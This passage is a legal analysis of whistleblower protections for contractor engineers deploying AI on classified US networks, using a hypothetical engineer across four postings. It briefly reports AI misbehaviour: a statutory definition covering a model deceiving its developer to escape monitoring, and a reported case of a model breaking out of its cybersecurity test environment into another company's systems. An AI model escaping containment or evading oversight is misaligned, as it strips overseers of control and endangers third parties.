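# Whistleblower protections for private-sector engineers on classified government AI work

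## Private engineers inside classified AI systems

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger through legally approved channels. The United States has dozens of these laws but no general one. Congress passed them for one industry or class of worker at a time, so a worker's rights depend on who employs her, what she reports and whom she tells.

AI companies employ engineers to install, adapt or monitor AI models inside the US government's classified networks. American law treats these engineers as contractor employees, meaning people who work for a company with a government contract or subcontract rather than for the government itself. Existing whistleblower laws fit them poorly. The main whistleblower statute for civil servants does not cover them. Much of what they know is classified, so an engineer who discloses it to a reporter, or even to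 a lawyer without the right clearance, may commit a crime. An agency can also end an engineer's work by cutting off her access to its network, even though it has never employed her.

### The 2026 agreements

AI companies had classified customers before 2026, but most of the large American developers signed up that year. On May 1 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX (which owns the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use".

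A department spokesperson said that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the department did not give a start date or a price. The first release that morning named seven companies. Oracle joined a few hours later and issued its own release about "classified cloud networks" (Oracle, 2026).

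The agreements cover two kinds of network. Impact Level 6 networks store and process information up to the secret level (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Breaking Defense described Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, described the plan by network, naming SIPR for secret material, JWICS for top secret, and then the department's special access programs (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). The same article reports that some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, but that portal is unclassified, so the figure doesn't measure use of the classified networks.

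Some of the classified systems are already in daily use. One is Maven, Palantir software that military staff use to combine intelligence and pick out targets. It ran on Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on Claude's use. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

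The Department of War's only description of what company staff do inside classified systems is that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities". The fullest account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published in February and amended in March. In it, OpenAI promised that cleared "forward-deployed" engineers would work alongside the customer and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, which includes classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It presented these arrangements as a way to check for itself that the department does not cross three red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

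This is a promise OpenAI made the day after it reached the deal, not a record of practice. It does show that the company counts its own cleared staff among the safeguards, and they can serve that purpose only if they can raise an alarm. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but in the same statement it described no way for an individual engineer to report something wrong and no protection for her if she does.

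Google's arrangement appears to keep its engineers further from the classified work. Google amended an existing Pentagon contract in late April, while researchers at the company protested, and a spokesperson said the deal included API access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). An API lets the customer's own software call the model, so few Google staff need to come near the classified work. The deal permits use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reported that the agreement also requires Google to help modify its AI, which some of its staff would have to do.

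### Clearances, compartments and contracts

The US government classifies secrets at three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, the level depends on how much harm to national security officials expect from a leak: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret information, and "exceptionally grave" damage for top secret information.

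A person is cleared when the government has found her eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. She cannot apply on her own; an employer or agency must sponsor her. Investigators look into her finances, foreign contacts and conduct, and a government adjudicator decides whether she is eligible. Before she can see classified information, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" that particular information for her work.

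Her employer needs a clearance too. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may handle classified information. Traditionally, a company gets one only when an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for specific work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes the decision for defense work. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said it would soon sponsor startups before they win major contracts and hold the clearance on their behalf for a period of years. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted a security agency official who said clearing such companies now takes a fifth or a sixth of the earlier time because the agency runs its checks in parallel. As a result, companies with no history of classified work, and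 presumably no practice in handling a classified complaint, will enter the field sooner.

Compartments restrict access further than the three classification levels do. Sensitive compartmented information is material about intelligence sources and methods, and each compartment has its own access list. Special access programs impose similar restrictions on information about certain weapons and operations. A person gains access to a compartment when an official "reads her in". Two engineers with top secret clearances may therefore be unable to discuss the same fault, and an engineer's manager or company lawyer may have no right to hear about it.

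The government also monitors the people it has cleared. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should monitor AI models as they already monitor people. It notes that cleared people are judged against a common set of adjudicative guidelines, vetted continuously under a program called Trusted Workforce 2.0, and have their activity monitored on every classified government network. Insider risk, as the paper describes it, includes harm done by an insider who believes she is doing right. Monitoring software will find it hard to distinguish an engineer who copies a folder of model outputs to prove her point from a thief.

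The nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF-312), is a contract between the individual and the United States that normally binds her for life. She promises not to pass classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and she acknowledges that she can lose her clearance and job and be prosecuted for a breach. People with access to compartmented information sign a further form. The SF-312 also preserves whatever rights existing statutes and executive orders give to whistleblowers, including the right to report to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. It creates no new rights, so an engineer has only the protection that other laws already give her.

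An engineer's rights can also depend on which agreement covers her work, and she may not know which one does. A prime contractor deals with the government directly, and a subcontractor supplies the prime. AI companies work in both roles. Claude reached classified networks as a component of Palantir's product, whereas OpenAI announced an agreement with the department itself. Some defense AI work is done under an "other transaction", a flexible agreement common for prototypes that is not a standard procurement contract.

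An engineer's protections can also depend on whether her customer belongs to the intelligence community, a legal category of 18 organizations. Two are independent: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Central Intelligence Agency. Nine are parts of the Defense Department: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; the Defense Intelligence Agency; the agencies responsible for satellite imagery and for spy satellites; and the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The other seven, in civilian departments, are the FBI, an office of the Drug Enforcement Administration, Coast Guard Intelligence, and the intelligence offices of the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury. An engineer who handles secret material every day for a tank brigade, for example, may never work for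 the intelligence community.

### What a whistleblower law consists of

Every whistleblower law has to settle six things, and a worker who falls short on any one of them usually has no case.

1. Who is covered. Some laws name a kind of worker, such as employees of contractors and subcontractors. Others name the agencies or industries served.
2. What may be reported. Breaches of law nearly always count. Gross waste of public money and abuse of authority often do. For AI work the category to watch is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, because it can apply where nobody has broken a law.
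3. To whom. A statute may accept a report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, a court or a manager, and may reject the same report to anyone else. A report whose content and recipient both qualify is a protected disclosure. An accurate report to the wrong person is not.
4. Which retaliation is banned. The usual word is reprisal, meaning a firing, demotion or other adverse action that someone takes because of a protected disclosure. The list of banned acts may leave out the one that hurts a cleared worker most, the loss of her access.
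5. Who decides. This may be a judge, a jury, the Labor Department or the head of the very agency that the report embarrassed. The rule of proof belongs here as well. Under the contributing-factor test, the worker need show only that her disclosure played some part in the reprisal, and the employer must then prove that it would have acted anyway.
6. What the remedy is. Back pay, damages and legal fees are common, as is an order to give the job back. An employer can obey that order and still be unable to put a cleared engineer back at her desk, because access to the network is the government's to give.

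### One engineer, four postings

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. An engineer works for a company that develops a large AI model. The customer uses the model to summarize incoming reports, and its staff act on the summaries. In the logs, she finds that when two reports describe similar events at different times, the model sometimes merges them and gives a place and time that appear in neither, with no indication of uncertainty. She cannot show that the fault has harmed anyone, and she knows of no law it breaks. Her manager accepts that the fault is real but wants it left out of the status report until the customer renews its contract. She objects in writing. A month later, the company takes her off the project and then dismisses her.

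In the first posting, she is a forward-deployed engineer of the kind OpenAI described, working on a secret network at an Army command. Her company's contract is with the Defense Department. Her customer is outside the intelligence community because the command moves troops and supplies and is not part of Army intelligence. The logs that prove her point are secret.

In the second she works at the NSA, which belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Postings like this appear to exist. In April the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company, according to two sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a later Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model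 and support its use. It is unclear whether those engineers take part in live operations. The agency can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to any engineer's conduct. Parts of it lost the newer Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). OpenAI said in March that serving the NSA would require a new agreement, so an engineer with the same job title there might have no lawful way to work inside the agency.

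The third posting is an Energy Department laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that Los Alamos shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Its uses include research on how plutonium ages. OpenAI had already promised in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that researchers with clearances would review uses and advise on AI safety. The legal setting is unusual because a private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the department's nuclear security agency. The engineer's colleagues there are mostly contractor employees too, and her own company may be a supplier to Triad rather than to the government. Some of her evidence may also be Restricted Data, a statutory class of nuclear weapons information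 with its own clearances.

In the fourth posting she stays on her company's commercial team and finds the same fault in the version the company sells to insurers. She has no clearance and has not signed an SF-312. The logs are company secrets that her employment contract requires her to keep, but she can show them to her own lawyer without checking whether the lawyer is cleared.

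## What ordinary AI employees and federal employees can rely on

Most AI company employees, like the engineer in the fourth posting, have no clearance, and in every state except Montana their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. An engineer who objects to a faulty model therefore has to find a statute or court ruling that forbids punishing her for that particular objection. Civil servants start from a better position because one federal act covers most of them, whatever their agency does, and provides its own investigator and tribunal.

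### Securities law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud that insiders had known about. The act forbids a publicly traded company from punishing an employee who reports mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule or of any federal law against defrauding shareholders. It covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee is protected even if she is wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

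Danger is not on that list, so a hazardous model matters under Sarbanes-Oxley only if somebody has lied about it. In the hypothetical case, the manager may be about to lie, since he or she wants to hide the fault from the insurer until it renews its contract. Getting money by deceiving a customer over email can be wire fraud. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's appeals board held that an employee who reports wire fraud need not connect it to shareholders, although some federal judges have been stricter. The engineer therefore has an argument about the deceit, but Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her if the manager had told the insurer everything and the insurer had not objected.

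Whether the act protects her also depends on how her employer is financed. Of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle belong to groups whose shares have long traded publicly. The act also covers a privately held developer if it registers shares with the SEC. It may also cover one that works as a contractor to a public company, because the Supreme Court extended protection to some contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014).

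An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision after another 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She can win reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The company cannot hold her to an earlier promise to arbitrate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money but sets a stricter condition. An employee can go straight to court and receives double back pay if she wins, but she must have reported to the SEC before the company retaliated. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, had told only senior managers about suspected securities violations when the company fired him. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not cover him. An engineer who raises a concern with her manager first, as most companies ask, may therefore lose the stronger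 remedy.

Dodd-Frank covers private companies because they also sell securities to investors. A developer could break securities law, even if it isn't listed on any exchange, by telling investors that its models had passed safety tests they had failed. An SEC rule also forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements violated this rule.

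Neither act has an exception for classified contracts, but an SEC lawyer or a Labor Department investigator has no automatic right to see the logs from a classified network.

### The contributing-factor test

Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining. Congress and several states have therefore reduced what a worker must prove about the employer's reason, usually through the contributing-factor test.

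Suppose the engineer's written objection counts as a protected disclosure. A month after she sends it, the company cuts five jobs from a team of forty because of a real budget problem. Her manager ranks her in the bottom five and notes that she is "difficult about the renewal". Her last review was good, but she has missed two deadlines since. Under a but-for rule, she would have to prove that she would still have her job if she had kept quiet, and the missed deadlines could defeat her claim. Under the contributing-factor test, she has to prove that the objection more likely than not played some part in her ranking. The note and the timing would probably be enough to prove that.

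The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have chosen her anyway. That standard is well above "more likely than not". A version of the list that includes her name and predates her objection might meet it, but a manager's later recollection that her work had been slipping probably would not.

The Supreme Court applied the test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage securities for UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor soon recommended cutting him from the staff, and UBS fired him in February 2012, not long after a strong performance review. UBS said the reason was financial. A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because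 the judge had not required proof that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that an employee must show that whistleblowing contributed to the firing but need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

In February 2025 the same appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case because the trial judge had told jurors that a factor counts if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court held that the report must actually have contributed to that decision. The ruling left Murray without a final judgment thirteen years after UBS dismissed him, despite his win in the Supreme Court.

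The test is also useless to an employee if no statute protects their report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination. The paper concludes that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation. I think the difficulty arises before proof, because a court never considers why the company acted unless a statute covers the objection.

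### State law

California's general rule is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. The version in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) forbids employers to stop employees from reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. It also bans retaliation and protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal act. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's supreme court confirmed that the contributing-factor test governs these claims.

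An employee can also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim judges developed for firings that violate a policy the state has already put into law. The California Chamber of Commerce's guide *Whistleblower Protections* tells employers that firing someone who reported such a violation would probably be wrongful on this ground even if section 1102.5 did not exist.

*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) is the closest California precedent to the engineer's situation. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and told managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. No statute directly covered his complaint, but federal aviation regulations required manufacturers to keep an inspection system, and the California Supreme Court let him rely on them. An engineer who reports a faulty AI model usually has no comparable regulations to rely on.

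Protections in other states vary. Texas courts recognize a public-policy claim only for an employee whose employer fired her for refusing to commit a crime. New York's protection is broader. Since 2022, its labor law has protected a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking.

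### California's SB 53

California went further for a small group of AI workers with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom had commissioned, had earlier argued that clear whistleblower protections could bring out information beyond what developers choose to publish. The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All the large American developers with classified agreements have probably passed that threshold with at least one model.

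However, few of their employees qualify. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths after someone steals a model's weights, deaths from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The cleared safety researchers whom OpenAI promised to keep "in the loop" would have a good claim to coverage. A forward-deployed engineer whose job is to make the model work for the customer might not, even if she finds the fault. The definition excludes independent contractors.

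A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or another covered employee with power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk has a demanding definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model must contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things in the incident:

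- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The hypothetical fault does not meet this test in any of the four postings. An insurer that pays the wrong claims will not lose a billion dollars in one incident. At the Army command, a wrong location in a summary could conceivably lead to a strike that kills more than 50 people, but the model would not have helped with a listed weapon or escaped anyone's control. People read its summaries and decided what to do, so there was at least some human oversight.

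The act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" in both its whistleblower chapter and its transparency rules. An engineer who worries that the military is using her company's model in a reckless but legal way therefore has no catastrophic-risk claim under SB 53. The exclusion doesn't cover a use that breaks federal law, but she would need reasonable cause to believe the use was illegal, and the facts and legal opinions that would establish whether it was may be classified.

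The exclusion could be read more narrowly. It covers risk "from" federal activity, a phrase the act does not define, so a defect that the company built into the model might count as a risk from the company, wherever the customer runs the model. The engineer's lawyer would surely argue this, and the company's lawyer would answer that there was no danger without the federal use.

Reporting a breach of the transparency rules may work better. Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework promises a risk review before each deployment and the company skips the review for a classified customer, a covered employee could report the broken promise without having to predict any deaths. But SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract term barring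 staff from discussing the program with state officials could defeat the employee's right to report to California's attorney general, though perhaps not her right to report to a federal authority.

For the people it covers, the act is fairly strong. It uses the contributing-factor test and lets a judge stop a dismissal during the case. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it a monthly update. That channel will normally be a company system, so a cleared engineer could not put classified details into it. The attorney general's annual reports on employees' disclosures do not begin until January 2027, so nobody outside the state government yet knows how often employees use the law.

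### Federal enclaves

State protections also may not apply on a military base. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive power to legislate for land that the federal government buys with a state's consent for forts, arsenals and "other needful Buildings". Lawyers call this land a federal enclave. State laws in force when the state gave up jurisdiction generally continue to apply there as federal law, so that the land is not left without rules. Laws the state passes later do not apply unless the state reserved the power to make them or Congress allows them.

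The date the state ceded the land can therefore decide a case. In *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012), a contractor employee at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico brought state-law claims over his dismissal. A federal appeals court ruled against him because New Mexico's courts had recognized those claims only after the state ceded the land in the 1950s. Sandia, one of the laboratories that share the classified Venado system, has its main campus on the same base.

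California's supreme court first recognized the public-policy claim in 1980, and the legislature enacted section 1102.5 a few years later and SB 53 in 2025. An engineer who works on a base that California ceded to the federal government during the Second World War could lose all three protections because they postdate the transfer.

The federal enclave doctrine does not cover all government property. Since 1940 the federal government has had to accept jurisdiction formally, and at many sites it has only partial jurisdiction or none. A secure room that the company leases in an office park is probably under ordinary state law. An engineer who divides her week between that room and a base may have different rights in each place, and she is unlikely to learn this from her badge or contract. Federal statutes such as Sarbanes-Oxley apply in both places.

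### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The campaign for a federal AI law began with employees who had nothing illegal to report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal.

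Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a line of industry-specific whistleblower laws that Congress began in 1978 with protections for nuclear workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, the same day.

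The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let current and former employees and independent contractors report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or an inadequate response to a danger that AI may create. The danger must be "substantial and specific", and it can be to public health, public safety or national security. The hypothetical engineer would have a far better case here than under SB 53. Her manager knows about the fault and has chosen not to act on it, so she would need to show that the danger is substantial and specific, but not that it could cause a minimum number of deaths.

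Sayidali and colleagues give a real example of the gap the bill would fill. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body.

The bill has no provision on classified information and no exception for intelligence agencies or lawful federal activity. Its definition of an employer includes contractors and subcontractors, so on its face it would cover an AI company's engineer at the NSA as well as her colleague on the commercial team. But it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it would not protect the engineer if she gave secret logs to someone with no right to see them. The permitted recipients include "any Member of Congress" and any regulatory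 or law enforcement agency, but the bill doesn't authorize them to receive secrets or set up a way to reach those who can. It also binds only the employer. If the agency cut off her access and the company then dismissed her because she had no work, she would have to show that the company itself had acted because of her report.

The bill's enforcement process follows the older industry laws. An employee would complain to the Labor Department, and after 180 days without a final decision she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract or arbitration clause could waive them. The bill gives her up to six years to sue, but she must first complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under rules borrowed from the aviation whistleblower law.

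Most of the bill's critics want it passed. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but argue that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet, and they want Congress to add tools that already exist elsewhere in federal whistleblower law. Their model is Dodd-Frank and the SEC's later rules, which targeted the tactics companies used to buy silence. Under the bill, an employee could not lose her rights by signing a contract like the one Kokotajlo refused, but the company would face no penalty for offering it, and many people who sign such a contract will believe it is binding. The bill also lacks financial awards like the SEC's, which can reach 30 percent of the penalties it collects. I think a named recipient cleared to receive their reports would help engineers on classified work more than either penalties or awards.

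As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the bill. *The Future of AI Regulation*, an undated article by Smulison for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, describes both versions as still pending. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists it as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 submitted that day. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

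Other federal bills could leave AI workers with less. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a Great American AI Act that included whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, is narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower section and repeats the exclusion for lawful federal activity. It also describes a clause that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and that is aimed at SB 53 among other laws. The clause does not cover whistleblowing, so California's ban on retaliation might survive. But SB 53 lets employees report two things, catastrophic risk and breaches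 of the state's transparency rules, and if those rules fell, employees could use it to report only catastrophic risk.

### What a civil servant has

A civilian analyst employed by the Army might notice the same merged reports in the summaries as the engineer in the first posting did. She could rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1989 and strengthened in 2012. It protects most federal employees, former employees and job applicants, but not contractors' employees.

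The analyst can disclose anything she reasonably believes is evidence that someone has broken a law, rule or regulation, abused their authority, grossly mismanaged the government's work or grossly wasted its money. She can also report what she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The 2012 amendments clarified that a report to her own supervisor still qualifies for protection, even if the supervisor was involved in the problem.

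The act places almost no limit on who can receive a disclosure of unclassified information. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a television reporter in 2003 that the government planned to pull marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The Transportation Security Administration fired him because its regulations banned the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him. The act does not protect public disclosures that a "law" specifically prohibits, but the Court held that an agency's regulation is not a law in that sense. MacLean's information was sensitive but not classified. The act does not protect public disclosure of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret, so the analyst could not take the secret logs to a reporter, but she could take them to an inspector general or the Special Counsel.

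She may also refuse an order that would require her to violate a law, rule or regulation, and the agency may not punish her for refusing. Congress added the words "rule or regulation" in 2017 because a federal appeals court had ruled the year before that the older text covered only orders to break a statute. The right does not extend to a lawful order that she considers dangerous or wrong. If her commander told her to keep using the model and no rule forbade it, she could report the fault, but the act would not excuse her from the work.

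The Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board enforce these rights. The office is an independent agency that investigates reprisal against federal workers, and it is unrelated to the special counsels who run criminal investigations. It can press an agency to reverse a dismissal or ask the board, a three-member tribunal for civil service cases, to suspend the dismissal for 45 days while the office investigates. The analyst can go to the board herself if the office closes her case or does not seek a remedy for her within 120 days. An administrative judge hears the evidence, the losing side can ask the board's members to review the decision, and she can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. No jury hears her claim at any stage, whereas the engineer on the commercial team would have a right to a jury trial under Sarbanes-Oxley.

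The board applies the contributing-factor test in a way that favors employees. An employee meets her burden if the official who punished her knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards that a reasonable person could connect the two. The board has often accepted gaps of a year or more. It then considers how strong the agency's stated reason was, what motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

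The act does not cover the FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the two satellite intelligence agencies or any other body the president designates as mainly an intelligence agency. Separate rules cover their employees. An NSA analyst working beside the engineer in the second posting could not use the procedure described here either.

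### The Special Counsel and the board in 2025 and 2026

That procedure depends on both institutions being staffed and willing to act. On February 7, 2025, President Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, about a year into a five-year term, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A district judge reinstated him. Over the next few weeks he challenged the mass firing of probationary employees, and at his request the board temporarily reinstated more than 5,000 of them at the Department of Agriculture. An appeals court then allowed his removal to take effect, and he dropped his case in March. In April his former office began telling fired probationary workers that it was closing their complaints.

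Jamieson Greer, who was also the US trade representative, took over as acting Special Counsel. Trump's nominee for the permanent post, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew in October 2025 after Politico published offensive text messages attributed to him.

From the spring of 2025 until October, when the Senate confirmed James Woodruff, the board did not have the two members it needs to decide appeals. Trump had fired one member, Cathy Harris, in February, and another retired at the end of that month. Harris returned briefly under a court order, but the Supreme Court let her removal stand while her case continued. Administrative judges kept hearing and deciding cases, but the board could not act when a losing party asked it to review a decision. Meanwhile, dismissed federal workers were filing far more appeals than usual. An earlier and longer gap, from 2017 to 2022, had left a backlog of about 3,800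 cases.

The board entered 2026 with two members and the power to decide cases again. In December 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld Harris's removal, which weakened the board's legal independence from the White House. An analyst who reports a fault in an AI program the president favors may now be asking for help from officials the president can fire for giving it.

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff whose jobs influence policy. The agency estimated that about 50,000 positions would move into it. Employees in those positions lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board. They also fall outside the part of the whistleblower act that the Special Counsel enforces, and their own agencies become responsible for protecting them from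 reprisal. The category could include a civil servant who drafts the rules for using AI on a classified network, but probably not an analyst who only reads AI-generated summaries.

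## The defense and civilian contractor statutes and their intelligence exception

The engineer at the Army command cannot use the civil servants' whistleblower act, but two other federal laws protect contractor employees. The defense contractor statute (10 U.S.C. 4701) covers people whose employers work for the Defense Department or NASA. The civilian contractor statute (41 U.S.C. 4712), which has nearly the same wording, covers people whose employers work for other federal agencies. Both apply to classified and unclassified contracts, and because they are federal laws, they apply on military bases where California's protections may not. But each has an exception for intelligence work that excludes the engineer at the NSA.

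### What the defense contractor statute protects

Congress passed the first version of the defense contractor statute in 1986 and has widened it several times since, mostly through annual defense bills. The current version, *Contractor employees* in the U.S. Code, protects employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It also protects personal services contractors, whom an agency supervises much like its own staff.

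To be protected, the employee must disclose information that she reasonably believes is evidence of gross mismanagement of a department contract or grant, gross waste of department funds, abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant, a violation of law related to a contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Violations of law expressly include those in the competition for a contract or its negotiation. That helps the engineer, because her manager wants the fault left out of the status report until the Army renews the contract. If hiding the fault breaks a rule on what the company must tell the government, she has a claim even if nobody accepts that the fault is dangerous.

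The statute lists seven kinds of recipient:

- a member of Congress, or someone representing a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress;
- a department employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract;
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
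- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

The officer who reads the model's summaries every morning is not on this list unless he also helps to manage the contract. If the engineer warns only him, she may have no protection, even though he is the person most at risk from the fault. Her own manager may not qualify either, because the company could argue that he was responsible for delivering software, not for dealing with misconduct. She can avoid that argument by sending the same objection to the compliance office, as long as it contains nothing classified.

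### The Army posting, date by date

Suppose she did that. Under the current text, her case could run as follows:

- **June 1, 2026.** She sends her written objection to her manager and the compliance office.
- **June 29, 2026.** The company takes her off the project.
- **July 1, 2026.** The company dismisses her.
- **September 1, 2026.** She files a reprisal complaint with the Defense Department's inspector general. The deadline is three years after the reprisal, so she could have complained about the dismissal as late as July 1, 2029.
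- **February 28, 2027.** The inspector general's 180 days run out. By then the office must report its findings to her, the company and the head of the agency, unless it rejects the complaint or she agrees to an extension.
- **March 30, 2027.** If the report arrived on the last permitted day, the agency head's 30 days to decide end here. This is also the 210th day since her complaint. If the agency head has denied relief or issued no order, she can take the company to federal court.
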